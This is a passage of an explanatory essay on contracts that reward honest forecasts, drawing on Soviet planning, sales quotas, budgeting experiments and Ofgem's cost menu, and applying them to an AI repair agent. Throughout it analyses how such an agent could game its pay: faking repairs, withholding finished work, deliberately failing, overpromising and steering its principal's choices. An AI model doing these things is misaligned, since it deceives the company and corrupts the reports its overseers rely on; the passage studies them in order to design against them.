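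*Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016) traces the study of which quantities a payer can elicit in this way to work on contracts in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* (Osband and Reichelstein, 1985), which considered a principal dealing with a firm that knows more about its future gains. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) lists Osband and Reichelstein among the sources for the result that, under some technical conditions, every scoring function that makes the mean the only best answer has this tangent form, apart from an optional term that depends only on the result. The form also works for several averages at once, so a company could ask for the expected number of repairs and the expected computing time together.

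For the software agent, let G(ŷ) = ŷ²/160. The contract then becomes a menu in which a higher promise brings a higher rate per repair and a larger fixed deduction.

| Promise | Pay per repair | Deduction | Average pay if the agent expects 70 | Average pay if the agent expects 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.875 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 39.4 |
| 80 | 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 90 | 1.125 | 50.6 | 28.1 | 39.4 |

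In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare such contracts to buying shares in a project. An agent that promises 80 repairs in effect pays 40 points for a claim to one point per repair. It would buy a larger claim only if it expected more repairs, and a shareholder has no reason to want the project to go badly.

Under this menu, the agent chooses the usual part of the program, because an average of 80 repairs earns it 40 points, while an average of 75 earns only 35.2. It also has no reason to stop once it has met its promise. For example, if each repair costs it 0.7 points and it has promised 80, it earns one point for every repair, both before and after the eightieth.

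The agent also has less reason to fake results. If it promised 100 and added 20 fakes on average, its pay would rise from 40 points to 62.5, before subtracting the cost of the fakes. It gains from this only if each fake costs less than about 1.13 points, whereas under the Weitzman scheme it gained from some faking at any cost below three points. Neither contract prevents faking when fakes cost almost nothing.

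Straight-line menus may also make better use of effort. In *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, Chen (2005) compared a menu of straight lines with a bonus that Gonik described in 1978. Gonik's bonus depends on the salesperson's own forecast and, like Weitzman's, has bends in it. In the model, sales depend on effort, luck and whether the market is good or bad. Only the salesperson knows the state of the market, and the firm has to plan production before the sales come in. The menu gave the firm a higher profit than Gonik's bonus in the numerical tests.

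According to Chen, the apparent reason is that Gonik's bonus can't lead the salesperson to work harder in one kind of market than in the other. The Weitzman scheme has a similar limitation, since preparation earns β per unit whatever the agent expects. Under the menu for the software agent, preparation earns 0.75 points per repair if the agent expects 60 repairs and 1.25 if it expects 100. Chen's tests are numerical, with a single cautious salesperson and two possible markets, so they don't show that a menu of straight lines always does better. But they include the value of early information to production, which some other comparisons leave out.

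The menu gives the agent less reason to be exact than the Weitzman scheme does. The agent loses 0.6 points if it overstates the average by ten repairs, but under the Weitzman scheme it loses 3.1 points if its promise is ten repairs above the best one. The company could choose a more sharply curved G, such as ŷ²/80 − ŷ, which has the same slope at 80 and doubles the loss from a misstatement. But this G slopes downwards below 40, so an agent that promised 30 would lose a quarter of a point for every repair it made. To prevent this, the company would have to add a piece rate that depends only on the result, as in the payments for completion time.

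If the agent promises the average outcome, the release manager also has no margin of safety. The agent could report an 80% quantile separately, but this contract wouldn't reward it for getting that number right.

Curvature also gives the agent a reason to make its weekly results uneven. Suppose it expects to fix 80 faults this week and 80 next week. It can promise 60 now, hold back 20 finished repairs and promise 100 next week. It then earns 22.5 + 62.5 = 85 points over the two weeks instead of 40 + 40 = 80, without fixing any more faults. Cai and colleagues describe the same property as a preference for certainty. If a coupon's value to a customer is the square of the chance that the customer buys it, then 50 certain sales and 50 certain refusals are worth 50 in total, while 100 customers who each have a 50% chance of buying are worth only 25.

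Checking each promise on its own won't reveal this trick, because once the agent has made a promise, producing more never lowers its pay. The company has to compare different plans over several weeks, or run its tests every time the agent changes the code, so that a repair counts in the week the agent makes it.

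## Checking what the promise itself sets in motion: resources, selection and later targets

A company that receives a promise on Monday usually acts on it before Friday. It may give more computing time to an agent that promises more, or hire whichever agent promises the most. It may also use Friday's result to set next week's target. All these responses affect what the agent earns, but the reliability formula, (γ − β)/(γ − α), leaves them out.

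### Promises that bring resources

Suppose the software company allocates computing time according to the agents' promises, and the fault list is too long for any agent to finish. An agent that promises 68 repairs gets the usual amount of time, and every result from 60 to 100 repairs is again equally likely. For each repair it promises beyond 68, it gets enough extra time to raise every possible result by r repairs.

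The agent still earns β for promising one more repair. But the result now rises by r as well, so a surplus shrinks, or a shortfall grows, by only 1 − r. The agent gives up (1 − r)α in a week with a surplus and (1 − r)γ in a week with a shortfall. It should stop where the average of these losses equals β, which gives a reliability of

p = (γ − β/(1 − r))/(γ − α)

The table uses the coefficients 0.5, 1 and 3.

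| r | Reliability | Best promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 73 |
| 0.4 | 53% | 86 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 128 |

With r at 0.2, the agent promises five more repairs than before, although the extra computing time adds only one to its average result. When r is two thirds, even in the worst weeks the agent loses only one point by promising an extra repair, the same amount it earns for the promise. Above two thirds, promising more always raises the agent's score, so its best promise has no upper limit.

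A lower reliability isn't necessarily a mistake. If the coefficients match what repairs are worth to the company and the computing time would otherwise sit idle, 70% is the best reliability for the company too. But the computing time usually has other uses, so the company should charge the agent what that time costs. With r at 0.2, a charge of 0.2 points per promised repair would bring the promise back to 68.

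The company's response can also make a promise harder to keep. If the company moves a helpful engineer to another project whenever the agent promises a lot, r is negative. When r is −0.2, the agent chooses a promise with 87% reliability.

Allocating resources based on promises can help offset a pay rule that encourages low promises. *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, by Fisher, Maines and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people stopped building slack into the budgets used to evaluate them when those budgets also determined how scarce resources were allocated. The Weitzman scheme leaves no such slack to remove, so the same pressure would make promises too high.

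### Promises that win work

The company might also use this week's promises to decide which vendor gets a larger contract next month. If the contract is worth 50 points to a vendor, and each promised repair raises its chance of winning by two percentage points, then each promised repair is worth an extra point. Call this amount w. The agent now earns β + w for each repair it promises, so the reliability becomes

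p = (γ − β − w)/(γ − α)

With w at 1, the reliability is 40%. The agent promises 84 repairs instead of 68 and falls short by 7.2 on average instead of 0.8. This lowers its weekly pay by 8 points but adds 16 points to the expected value of the contract. If w is above 2, even the full penalty for a missing repair is less than the agent gains by promising it.

The company could restore 80% reliability by raising γ from 3 to 8, but this would also make it more profitable to fake repairs. Alternatively, it could subtract w from β and pay nothing for the promise itself, because the prospect of the contract already rewards the agent for promising more. This requires an accurate estimate of w. If w is actually 1.2 and the company subtracts 1, reliability is 72%.

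Choosing the highest promise causes trouble even if no agent exaggerates. Suppose ten equally good agents try to work out the best promise, and each misses the correct figure of 68 repairs by up to ten in either direction, with every error equally likely. The highest of the ten promises will average about 76, which any of these agents would keep only 60% of the time. The company has in effect selected the agent that overestimated itself most. It would do better to compare how often each agent has kept its past promises and by how much it has missed the others.

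The same selection can lead AI models to overpromise even if no one rewards overpromising in training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictive model could come to influence events in order to improve its score, including economic competition and population-based training, in which developers train many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best. A vendor that keeps whichever version wins the most contracts would select for high promises in this way.

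### Deducting the forecaster's stake in the decision

Subtracting w is a simple case of Boutilier's method for forecasters who care what the principal does. The principal chooses any proper scoring rule and deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision that follows. The forecast then affects the forecaster's total payoff only through the score, so an honest forecast is again the best choice. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes such a forecaster honest has this form.

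In his example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. If a booking is worth 10 points to the forecaster, the mayor should deduct 10 points from the forecaster's score whenever she books the hall. She only has to promise the deduction for each venue in advance, and doesn't have to say what chance of rain would make her book the hall.

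The forecaster might prefer not to take part, because if he expects the mayor to book the hall anyway, he can say nothing and keep his 10 points. To ensure he takes part whatever he expects, the mayor may have to raise her payment by as much as his whole stake. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult experts whose stakes are small or whose interests are close to their own, unless they can require a forecast, as an employer can.

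The mayor may know the stake only roughly. If she can place each possible stake within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most δ by misreporting. Suppose she pays him 100 times the combined score from pass/fail jobs, 2qx − q², and δ is one point. Overstating the chance of rain by ten percentage points then lowers his pay by one point on average, so he will never misstate it by more than ten percentage points. He has most to gain near the forecast at which the mayor would change venue, but there the two venues are worth almost the same to her, so a small misstatement does her little harm.

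Boutilier assumes that the forecast and the decision don't affect the event, and that the principal sees the outcome whatever she decides. For example, where the ceremony takes place doesn't affect whether it rains. A forecast of customer demand may also meet these assumptions, but a promise of repairs does not, because a company that hires one agent never finds out how many faults another would have fixed.

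### When a forecast changes the odds

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers forecasts that change the event they predict. In his drift model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early and push up prices. In his reversion model, an extreme forecast moves the probability towards 50%. This can happen when a candidate seems certain to win and supporters don't bother to vote.

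Suppose a software release has a 70% chance of success, and the company's reaction to the agent's forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, an agent that forecasts 70% averages −0.21. If it forecasts 80%, the true chance rises to 72.5% and its average improves to −0.205. The higher forecast is less accurate, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the score by slightly more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

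Chan proves that this happens under both models and with every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. The agent reports a probability further from 50% than the original under drift, and closer to 50% under reversion. Fines for dishonesty reduce the problem but can't eliminate it. If the expected fine equals the square of the misstatement, the agent in the example says about 73%. Larger fines bring its answer closer to 70%, but never all the way.

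The combined score makes the exaggeration worse, because raising the chance of success earns the agent money directly. If a forecast moves the chance of success a tenth of the way toward the forecast figure, the agent says 72.5% under the Brier score and about 79% under the combined score. If it moves the chance a quarter of the way, the agent does best under the combined score by saying 100%. The company may welcome the higher chance of success, but it can't plan around that forecast.

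Chan proposes paying a flat amount for any forecast and using audits to keep the forecaster honest. The expected fine must rise with the distance between the forecast and the original probability, so the auditor must already know something about that probability. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

For an AI agent, a company could at least estimate the original probability of success. It could run 50 copies of the agent on the same job without acting on the forecast, count the successes, and reduce the training reward according to the forecast's error. Doing this for every job would be expensive and would make the forecast pointless, but the company could do it for a random sample of jobs.

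### One forecast for each possible response

Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose a release will succeed if an extra engineer joins the project and fail otherwise, and the company sends the engineer only when the agent says failure is more likely than success. The release will then succeed if the agent predicts failure and fail if it predicts success.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, solve this problem by asking for a forecast under each response. The agent states the chances of success with and without the engineer. Both forecasts can be correct, provided they influence the release only through the decision about the engineer. If a low forecast also led the testers to work overtime, the forecasts would have to account for overtime too.

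Correct answers now exist, but the agent may still score better by giving false ones. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker has two options, with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and takes the one with the higher forecast. An honest agent averages −0.25 under the Brier score. If it says 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse one, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the agent's average improves to −0.19. Since nobody tries the better option, the false forecast for it never lowers the agent's score.

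Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. If nothing restricts how the principal reacts to forecasts, a payment that depends only on the forecasts, the option taken and its result can't guarantee correct answers unless the payment is constant.

The problem becomes manageable when the principal always takes the option that looks best for it. The combined score then works in this example, because it pays an honest agent 0.25 on average if the company takes the better option and 0.06 if it takes the worse one, so both prefer the same option. They might disagree if the less likely success were worth more to the company, so it is safer to pay the agent a share of what the company actually gains, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest.

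As with pass/fail jobs, the company can add a small proper score to get the exact odds. Boeken and colleagues keep the score's range below the smallest difference in average value between any two options, so that the agent can never gain more from the score than it loses by causing a worse choice. The company has to know that difference in advance. In the example, where success is worth one point, it is 0.25. The Brier score could have a weight of nearly four there before the agent gained by lying, but keeping the range below 0.25 is safe for any two options this far apart.

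Their other method removes the advantage of easy forecasts. The average Brier penalty is the squared error of the forecast plus p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is. An agent that steers the company towards predictable events is reducing the second part. The company can estimate that part from repeated trials and take it out. If f is the forecast and a fraction s of n trials succeed, the penalty becomes

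(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

If the agent forecasts a 70% chance of success and six of ten trials succeed, the estimated penalty is 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the average equals the squared error of the forecast. The company needs at least two trials under each response it actually takes, which is easier to arrange with copies of an AI agent than with a product launch. A correct forecast has an average penalty of zero even when it predicts certain failure, so the company still has to pay for success separately.

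The company could also sometimes choose at random. If it takes every option with some known probability and divides the agent's score by the probability of the option it took, a lie about any option lowers the agent's average score by as much as it would if the company always took that option. Boeken and colleagues credit this approach to Yiling Chen and others. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, even rarely.

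Hudson proposes competition instead. Two or more agents forecast the result of each option, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. An option that is easy to predict raises every agent's score, so no agent gains by steering the company towards it. Hudson proves that the company then gets its preferred option, assuming that all the agents know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence the choice. Models that had already learned to influence it unlearned this faster under competition than when Hudson only removed the incentive.

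This competition suits outside forecasters better than the agent doing the work, because that agent can win by failing on purpose. If it forecasts a 0% chance of success, its rival forecasts 70%, and it then deliberately fails, it beats the rival by 0.49 points under the Brier score.

### Why a good week can lead to less work

The tentative target doesn't affect the best promise within one week, but it creates the ratchet effect if the company bases it on earlier results. Suppose the company keeps the tentative bonus at 50 points and sets each tentative target equal to the previous week's result. A repair beyond the promise then raises the agent's pay by α this week but lowers it by β next week, because pay falls by β for every unit of the tentative target. With the usual coefficients, the agent gains half a point this week and loses one point next week. An agent that can hold back will therefore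 stop once it has kept its promise.

The agent will also promise less. Promising one more repair earns it a point this week. If it makes the repair, its target rises and it loses that point next week. If it doesn't, it loses two points immediately. It therefore gains nothing by promising more than the 60 repairs it is sure to make.

An agent that promises 68 repairs every week and fixes all the faults it can averages 42 points, because its tentative targets average 80. An agent that promises 60 and stops there earns 50 points, but the company loses 20 repairs a week. An agent gains by doing all it can only in the last week of the contract, when it has no later target to keep low.

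Raising the target more gradually doesn't help much. If the company moves it only halfway towards each new result, an extra repair loses the agent half a point next week, a quarter of a point the week after, and so on. The total loss still approaches one point. An agent gains from the delay only if it cares less about later pay or the contract will end soon.

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) modelled an enterprise that weighs current rewards against harder later targets over many periods. Snowberger had already extended the 1976 model to two periods, in which planners adjust the tentative target to past performance and the firm reacts. He presented this as only the beginning of a difficult subject. In such a model, neither the promise nor the result can be analysed alone, because the agent chooses both with the next target in mind.

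### Fixing the terms in advance

The Soviet reform fixed each year's tentative target and the coefficients at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman expected the longer delay to ease the ratchet effect, but delay alone doesn't reduce the cost of a harder target. If planners base the next plan on average output over the previous five years, an extra unit of output raises each of the next five targets by a fifth of a unit, so the total cost is still β. Only a manager who expects to change jobs before the next plan can ignore it.

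Setting later targets from the last year alone would be worse. An extra unit in that year would raise all five later targets by a full unit and cost the enterprise 5β. With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, that exceeds the penalty for a missing unit, so the enterprise would gain by falling short on purpose.

The enterprise must also believe that the planners will not change the terms. Weitzman notes that the instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations. Soviet authorities had previously adjusted incentive schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. He warns that doing this systematically would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

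Freixas and colleagues analyse what happens when the planner can't commit itself at all. Their firm is either more or less productive, and the planner learns about it from the first period's output. An example with their type of cost function shows the productive firm's dilemma. Suppose a company pays one point per repair and charges a fixed fee. A less productive agent would make 60 repairs and a more productive one 80, and the more productive agent would earn 40 points after its own costs and before the fee. If it stops at 60 to hide its productivity, it earns 37.5 points, which is 2.5 fewer. But the next fee will take its whole profit if the company recognises it as more productive, and will leave it 10 points if the company mistakes it for the less productive agent.

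The productive agent therefore hides what it can do unless it values next period's pay at less than a quarter of this period's. The company can discourage hiding by paying more per repair in the first period. Doubling the rate quadruples what the agent loses by hiding to 10 points, as much as it could gain. Freixas and colleagues find that when a higher rate increases the loss from hiding, as it does here, the best first-period rate is at least as high as the best rate in a one-period contract.

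Competition can also protect an agent that reveals its ability. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial when firms and workers were tied to each other. Competition in the labour market almost eliminated these effects, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A vendor that can take its agent to another customer has similar protection, but an agent trained by the company that uses it has no such alternative.

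Rising targets don't prove that a ratchet effect exists. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer studied senior managers through nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after good results, but managers who had done well found their next targets easier, on average. The researchers therefore reject the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the idea that firms can use good results to update a target without taking away the whole reward. The managers judged difficulty themselves, so the surveys don't directly show how much effort anyone held back.

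A payment rule that prevents understatement in a single period also needs testing over several periods, with later targets that depend on earlier results. *The effects of pay schemes and ratchets on budgetary slack and performance* (Chow, Cooper and Haddad, 1991) reports a multiperiod experiment on these effects.

### Promises due after the episode ends

How an AI agent responds to later targets depends on which rewards its training counts. If each week is a separate episode and the training program adds up the reward only within that week, holding back on Friday earns the agent nothing, because next week's harder target lowers the reward of a different episode. The reward itself should then not produce the ratchet effect. This is a deduction from how the program computes rewards, and the selection pressures on Hudson's list could make it wrong. If developers keep the model versions with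 the highest pay over several months, they may select versions that hold back. The vendor also stays in business from week to week, so it has its own reason to tell the agent to stop at 60.

The same short horizon makes later penalties ineffective. Suppose one run of the agent makes the promise on Monday and ends, and other runs do the repairs. The first run earns β per promised repair when it signs, and the company deducts the shortfall on Friday. The first run's episode then contains only the reward, so the agent will learn to promise as much as the company accepts.

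A less extreme version of the problem affects any agent that cares less about Friday's pay than Monday's. Let v be the weight it gives to Friday's pay, with Monday's at 1. If the company pays β at signing and settles the rest at delivery, the reliability becomes

p = (γ − β/v)/(γ − α)

This has the same form as the formula for resources. At a weight of 0.8, the reliability is again 70%, and at a weight of one third or below, the penalty no longer limits the promise. If the company instead pays everything at delivery, the same weight applies to all three coefficients and cancels out, so the agent returns to 80% reliability.

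Rewarding the agent at delivery doesn't help if Monday's episode has already ended with a reward of zero for every promise. The training program has to keep a record of the episode, wait for Friday's result and then compute the reward. Developers would have to wait six months to learn from a promise due in six months, and by then they may have replaced the model that made it. They could train mainly on promises due soon, but they would have to check separately whether the agent is equally careful with long-term ones.

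The company must also decide how to reward the runs that make repairs. If only the run that made the promise is rewarded, the others have no reason to fix anything. If five runs share the reward equally, each gets a fifth of the benefit of its own work. For example, a repair that prevents a shortfall adds three points to the total, but only 0.6 to the reward of the run that makes it. If that run loses 0.8 points for the computing it uses, it would leave the fault alone. Giving every run the full reward avoids this. Doing so adds no expense in training, but paying five separate vendors in full would cost five times as much. Full rewards also slow learning, because a careful promise on Monday can earn a low reward when a run on Thursday goes badly.

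The Weitzman formula could also be split between runs. The run that makes the promise would take the penalties for error, and each working run would earn β for every repair it makes. The first run then has a reason to state the right quantile, and it can't reduce the error by doing worse work, since it does none. But a working run earns only one point for a repair that prevents a shortfall, while that repair is worth three under the whole scheme. The company would therefore lose some of the late effort that makes promises more dependable.

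Sharing credit across episodes can also bring back the ratchet effect. If an agent's reward includes everything earned over the next ten weeks, it has a reason to keep this week's results low, because high results would raise its later targets. The company should credit each episode with the outcome of its own promise, even if that outcome arrives late, but not with the pay from later promises. It can also base the next tentative target on the length of the fault list or the results of other agents, which this agent can't lower by stopping early.

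## What happened when managers, salespeople and utilities were paid this way

### Soviet enterprises after 1971

Few figures exist on how many Soviet enterprises volunteered higher targets under the rule Weitzman analysed. The best evidence on why managers held back comes from the conditions they worked under.

One of these was unreliable supply. *Ratchet Effect*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes persistent shortages and deliveries that might be late, incomplete or of poor quality. Suppose a manager's factory can make 100 units if its steel arrives and only 60 if it doesn't, and the coefficients are again 0.5, 1 and 3. He should promise 100 only if the steel is at least 80% likely to arrive. If the chance is 75%, each unit he promises beyond 60 loses him an eighth of a point on average, so his best promise is 60, although the factory will usually make 100. That promise honestly reflects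 the risk from his suppliers, though the planners might take it for understatement.

Other bonuses could also outweigh the reward for a higher target. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues analyse a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it, while his superiors base each new target on past results. They question the conventional view that such a manager will produce less than he can. Even so, the fixed bonus gives him a reason not to volunteer a higher target. An enterprise that considers every result from 60 to 100 equally likely might promise 68 under Weitzman's formula alone. If it also receives a 20-point bonus for fulfilling the plan, each unit it promises above 60 lowers its chance of getting that bonus by one fortieth, an average loss of half a point. Its best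 promise is then 60, the amount it is sure to reach.

The *Ratchet Effect* entry suggests that this kind of bonus mattered. During perestroika, in the second half of the 1980s, policy makers lengthened the plan period to five years to relieve the pressure of rising targets. But managers still relied on their suppliers, and their bonuses still depended most on meeting the annual output target.

The main fault therefore seems to lie in the planners' behavior rather than in the formula itself. They paid for fulfilling the annual plan, raised later targets after good results and kept the power to change the terms. There is little sign that managers misunderstood the rule, and even a manager who understood it perfectly could have had good reasons to leave his target unchanged.

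### Budgeting experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can remove the unreliable suppliers and the later targets. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) asked participants to act as subordinates who did a production task and helped set their own budgets. They paid some participants under a truth-inducing rule and others under a rule that encouraged slack. They also varied whether the subordinates knew more than their superiors about how well they could perform.

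Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing rule when the subordinates had private information, but did not differ significantly between the two rules when they didn't. This is probably because a superior who knows what a subordinate can do doesn't need to pay for the truth, since both would know if a budget was too low. The effect of the pay rule on performance also depended on who had the information. The formula is therefore worth its complexity to a company only if the agent knows something the company can't easily find out.

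The experiment defined slack as expected performance minus the budget, so an honest margin of safety also counted as slack. Risk-averse participants leave a wider margin. Unless researchers measure risk preferences, they can't tell whether a participant set a low budget to deceive or because they feared the penalty. Waller (1988) studied truth-inducing pay and risk preferences together in *Slack in participative budgeting*.

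Getting managers to report truthfully is harder when several divisions want the same resource. For this case, economists have proposed the Groves mechanism, which pays each manager according to the actual profit of their own division and the profit that the other divisions report. A manager who exaggerates takes resources from a division that would have used them better, and loses pay because that division's reported profit falls.

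*Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) reviews experiments on the Groves mechanism. In one with two subordinates, by Chow, Hirst and Shields (1994), participants reported more truthfully under the Groves mechanism than under a Weitzman scheme or a rule that paid each manager for division profit. In another, by Chow, Hwang and Liao (2000), participants misrepresented their prospects less often, and by less, under the Groves mechanism than under a contract like Osband and Reichelstein's.

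Arnold and colleagues point out that the alternative rules weren't designed for divisions that compete for resources, and don't reward honesty in that setting. The Weitzman scheme therefore did poorly more because it was used outside its assumptions than because Weitzman's mathematics was wrong. But participants weren't fully truthful under the Groves mechanism either, although honesty was their best choice in theory.

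Arnold and colleagues then tested whether managers would collude if they could talk. Participants played ten rounds as managers of two divisions. Each learned how productive their own division was and reported a figure to headquarters, which used the reports to divide the resource.

An example based on their model shows why managers are tempted to collude. Two equally productive divisions share ten engineers. With five engineers each, both divisions earn $82,500. Each manager receives 10% of the sum of his own division's actual profit and the other's reported profit, so honest reports earn each of them $16,500. Now suppose they agree to exaggerate their productivity by the same amount. Headquarters still gives each division five engineers, but it believes that each earns $92,500. Each manager's pay rises by $1,000 to $17,500, although the company earns no more. A manager who breaks the agreement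 and reports honestly earns $17,600, so honesty is still better for him, but only by $100.

Some participants in the experiment could send each other anonymous messages but couldn't make binding agreements. On average, they misrepresented more than three times as much as participants who couldn't communicate, and their misrepresentation stayed high through the final rounds. Random audits reduced the exaggeration but did not end the collusion. There was still some misrepresentation among participants who couldn't communicate, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to an incomplete understanding of the mechanism or to concern for the other player.

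They also tried giving both managers a share of the whole company's actual profit. In the example, two managers who exaggerate equally gain nothing under this rule, because the engineers still go to the right places and the actual profit doesn't change. The danger is that the managers exaggerate by different amounts. Participants' reports matched an equilibrium in only 30% of cases when they couldn't communicate, but in 75% when they could. Communication had helped them cheat under the Groves mechanism, but here it helped them coordinate. Headquarters earned more under profit sharing than under any version of the Groves mechanism.

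### Salespeople who forecast their own sales

Salespeople often know their customers better than the company does, and the factory needs their forecasts to plan production. In 1978 Gonik described a plan at IBM Brazil that paid salespeople for both their sales and their forecasts. The company gave each salesperson an objective, O. The salesperson replied with a forecast, F, and later achieved actual sales, A. A grid then gave the pay, in points:

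60(A + F)/O if sales reached the forecast

60(3A − F)/O if they fell short

The table shows two rows of the grid for an objective of 100.

| Actual sales | Forecast 50 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 150 | Forecast 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| 150 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 150 |

A salesperson who sells 100 earns the most if she forecast 100. A forecast of 50 would have earned her 60 × 1.5 = 90 points, and a forecast of 150 would have earned her 60 × (3 − 1.5) = 90. In each column, pay rises with sales.

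This is Weitzman's scheme with different numbers. With an objective of 100, each unit of the forecast earns 1.2 points, each unit beyond it earns 0.6, and each unit short of it subtracts 1.8. The reliability is (1.8 − 1.2)/(1.8 − 0.6), or 50%, so a salesperson who cares only about average pay should forecast the median.

Gonik's grid divides everything the salesperson earns by her objective, whereas the Soviet tentative target only changed a fixed sum. If she persuades the company to lower her objective from 100 to 80, forecasting and selling 100 earns her 150 points instead of 120. If the company also sets next year's objective at this year's sales, she gains little from an exceptional year. With an objective of 100, forecasting and selling 110 earns her an extra 12 points this year, but she loses about 11 points next year if she returns to 100.

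Chen found that a menu of straight-line contracts earned the firm more than Gonik's scheme, but the comparison assumed that every salesperson forecasts equally well. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* drops this assumption. In its scheme, each salesperson reports a whole distribution of possible sales, because the cost of having too much or too little stock depends on the spread as well as the average. Two salespeople might both expect to sell 100 units, but one can narrow the range to 90–110 and the other only to 60–140.

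The paper proves that if each type of salesperson always forecasts with its own level of precision, the firm can offer contracts that get both types to reveal which type they are and work as hard as the firm wants. Better forecasters earn more on average. However, these contracts may pay a salesperson less for selling more. Someone near the end of a quarter could then gain by delaying an order, so the contracts are risky wherever sales are easy to shift between quarters. The paper also notes that Chen did not claim his menu was the best possible contract.

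These comparisons are theoretical, and Gonik's article describes one company's plan. Neither shows how the same salespeople would have forecast under imposed quotas, and independent field tests of self-chosen quotas are hard to find. The formula gives the right incentives within one year, but there is too little evidence to say whether salespeople understood it or managers kept to its terms.

McKinsey's *A better procurement incentive model* proposes a Weitzman scheme for the people who buy a company's supplies, who would promise savings instead of output. It says the approach has been used little or not at all outside the Soviet Union, and suggests that the scheme's Soviet origin may be one reason. It gives an invented example and reports no results.

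McKinsey's proposal also shows how easily haggling can return. To set each buyer's rate, management chooses a suitable bonus and divides it by its estimate of the available savings. If the bonus is €10,000 and management thinks the buyer can save €1 million, the rate is 1%. If he convinces management that he can save only €500,000, the rate is 2%, and he can then promise the full million, deliver it and collect €20,000. McKinsey is right that the buyer will promise honestly at either rate, but he can earn more by misleading management while it is setting the rate.

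### Ofgem's menu for cost forecasts

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has left a much fuller record. The companies that run gas and electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much they may recover from customers over several years. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it gains by convincing Ofgem that its costs will be high.

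Frontier Economics' *Output 2* (2014), a report for New Zealand's electricity networks, describes how this problem became acute in Britain. For the period from 2005 to 2010, the electricity distribution companies forecast that their investment would rise by up to 40% overall. Yet in the first three years of the previous period, they had spent nearly 12% less than Ofgem allowed. Ofgem responded with a menu that it first called a sliding scale and later the Information Quality Incentive, or IQI.

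Ofgem estimated what each company would need if it were efficient, and used this estimate as a benchmark. The company's forecast, as a percentage of the benchmark, determined its allowance, the share of any saving it kept or overspending it bore, and a payment or penalty at the start. The table gives part of the menu for electricity distribution from 2015 to 2023, as reproduced in the Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015). All figures except the share are percentages of the benchmark.

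| | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Opening payment | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Total if it spends 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Total if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Total if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| Total if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 |

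If a company expects to spend 100 but forecasts 110, its allowance rises to 102.5. It keeps 55% of the 2.5 it doesn't spend, or about 1.4, and an opening payment of 0.1 brings its total to 1.5. An honest forecast of 100 would leave it no saving to share but earn it an opening payment of 1.7. Without the opening payments, the company would earn nothing by forecasting 100, 1.4 by forecasting 110 and 3.4 by forecasting 130. Ofgem chose the opening payments to remove the advantage of inflating a forecast. In each of the last four rows, the total is highest where the forecast matches the spending.

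In each column, the company's total falls in a straight line as its spending rises, because it keeps a fixed share of every pound it saves. The menu is therefore a tangent contract, with costs in place of repairs, and a company that is unsure of its costs and cares only about average profit should forecast its average cost. Keeping a share of the savings also gives the company a reason to save money after it has made its forecast.

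But the reward for accuracy was small. In this menu, the company's share falls by half a percentage point for each point it adds to its forecast. If it misstates its expected spending by d points, it loses 0.0025d² percent of its benchmark. A company with a £1 billion benchmark that overstates by ten points therefore loses only £2.5 million. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, gives a more extreme case from gas distribution. A company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received only £0.3 million less than it would have with an accurate forecast.

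Frontier Economics found that a cautious company could give Ofgem a forecast that was too high, using this weakness to reduce its risk while giving up only a little profit. Suppose a company is equally likely to spend 100 or 120. Under the menu for 2010 to 2015, forecasting 120 instead of the average, 110, would lower its average total by only 0.25 and reduce its loss if it spent 120.

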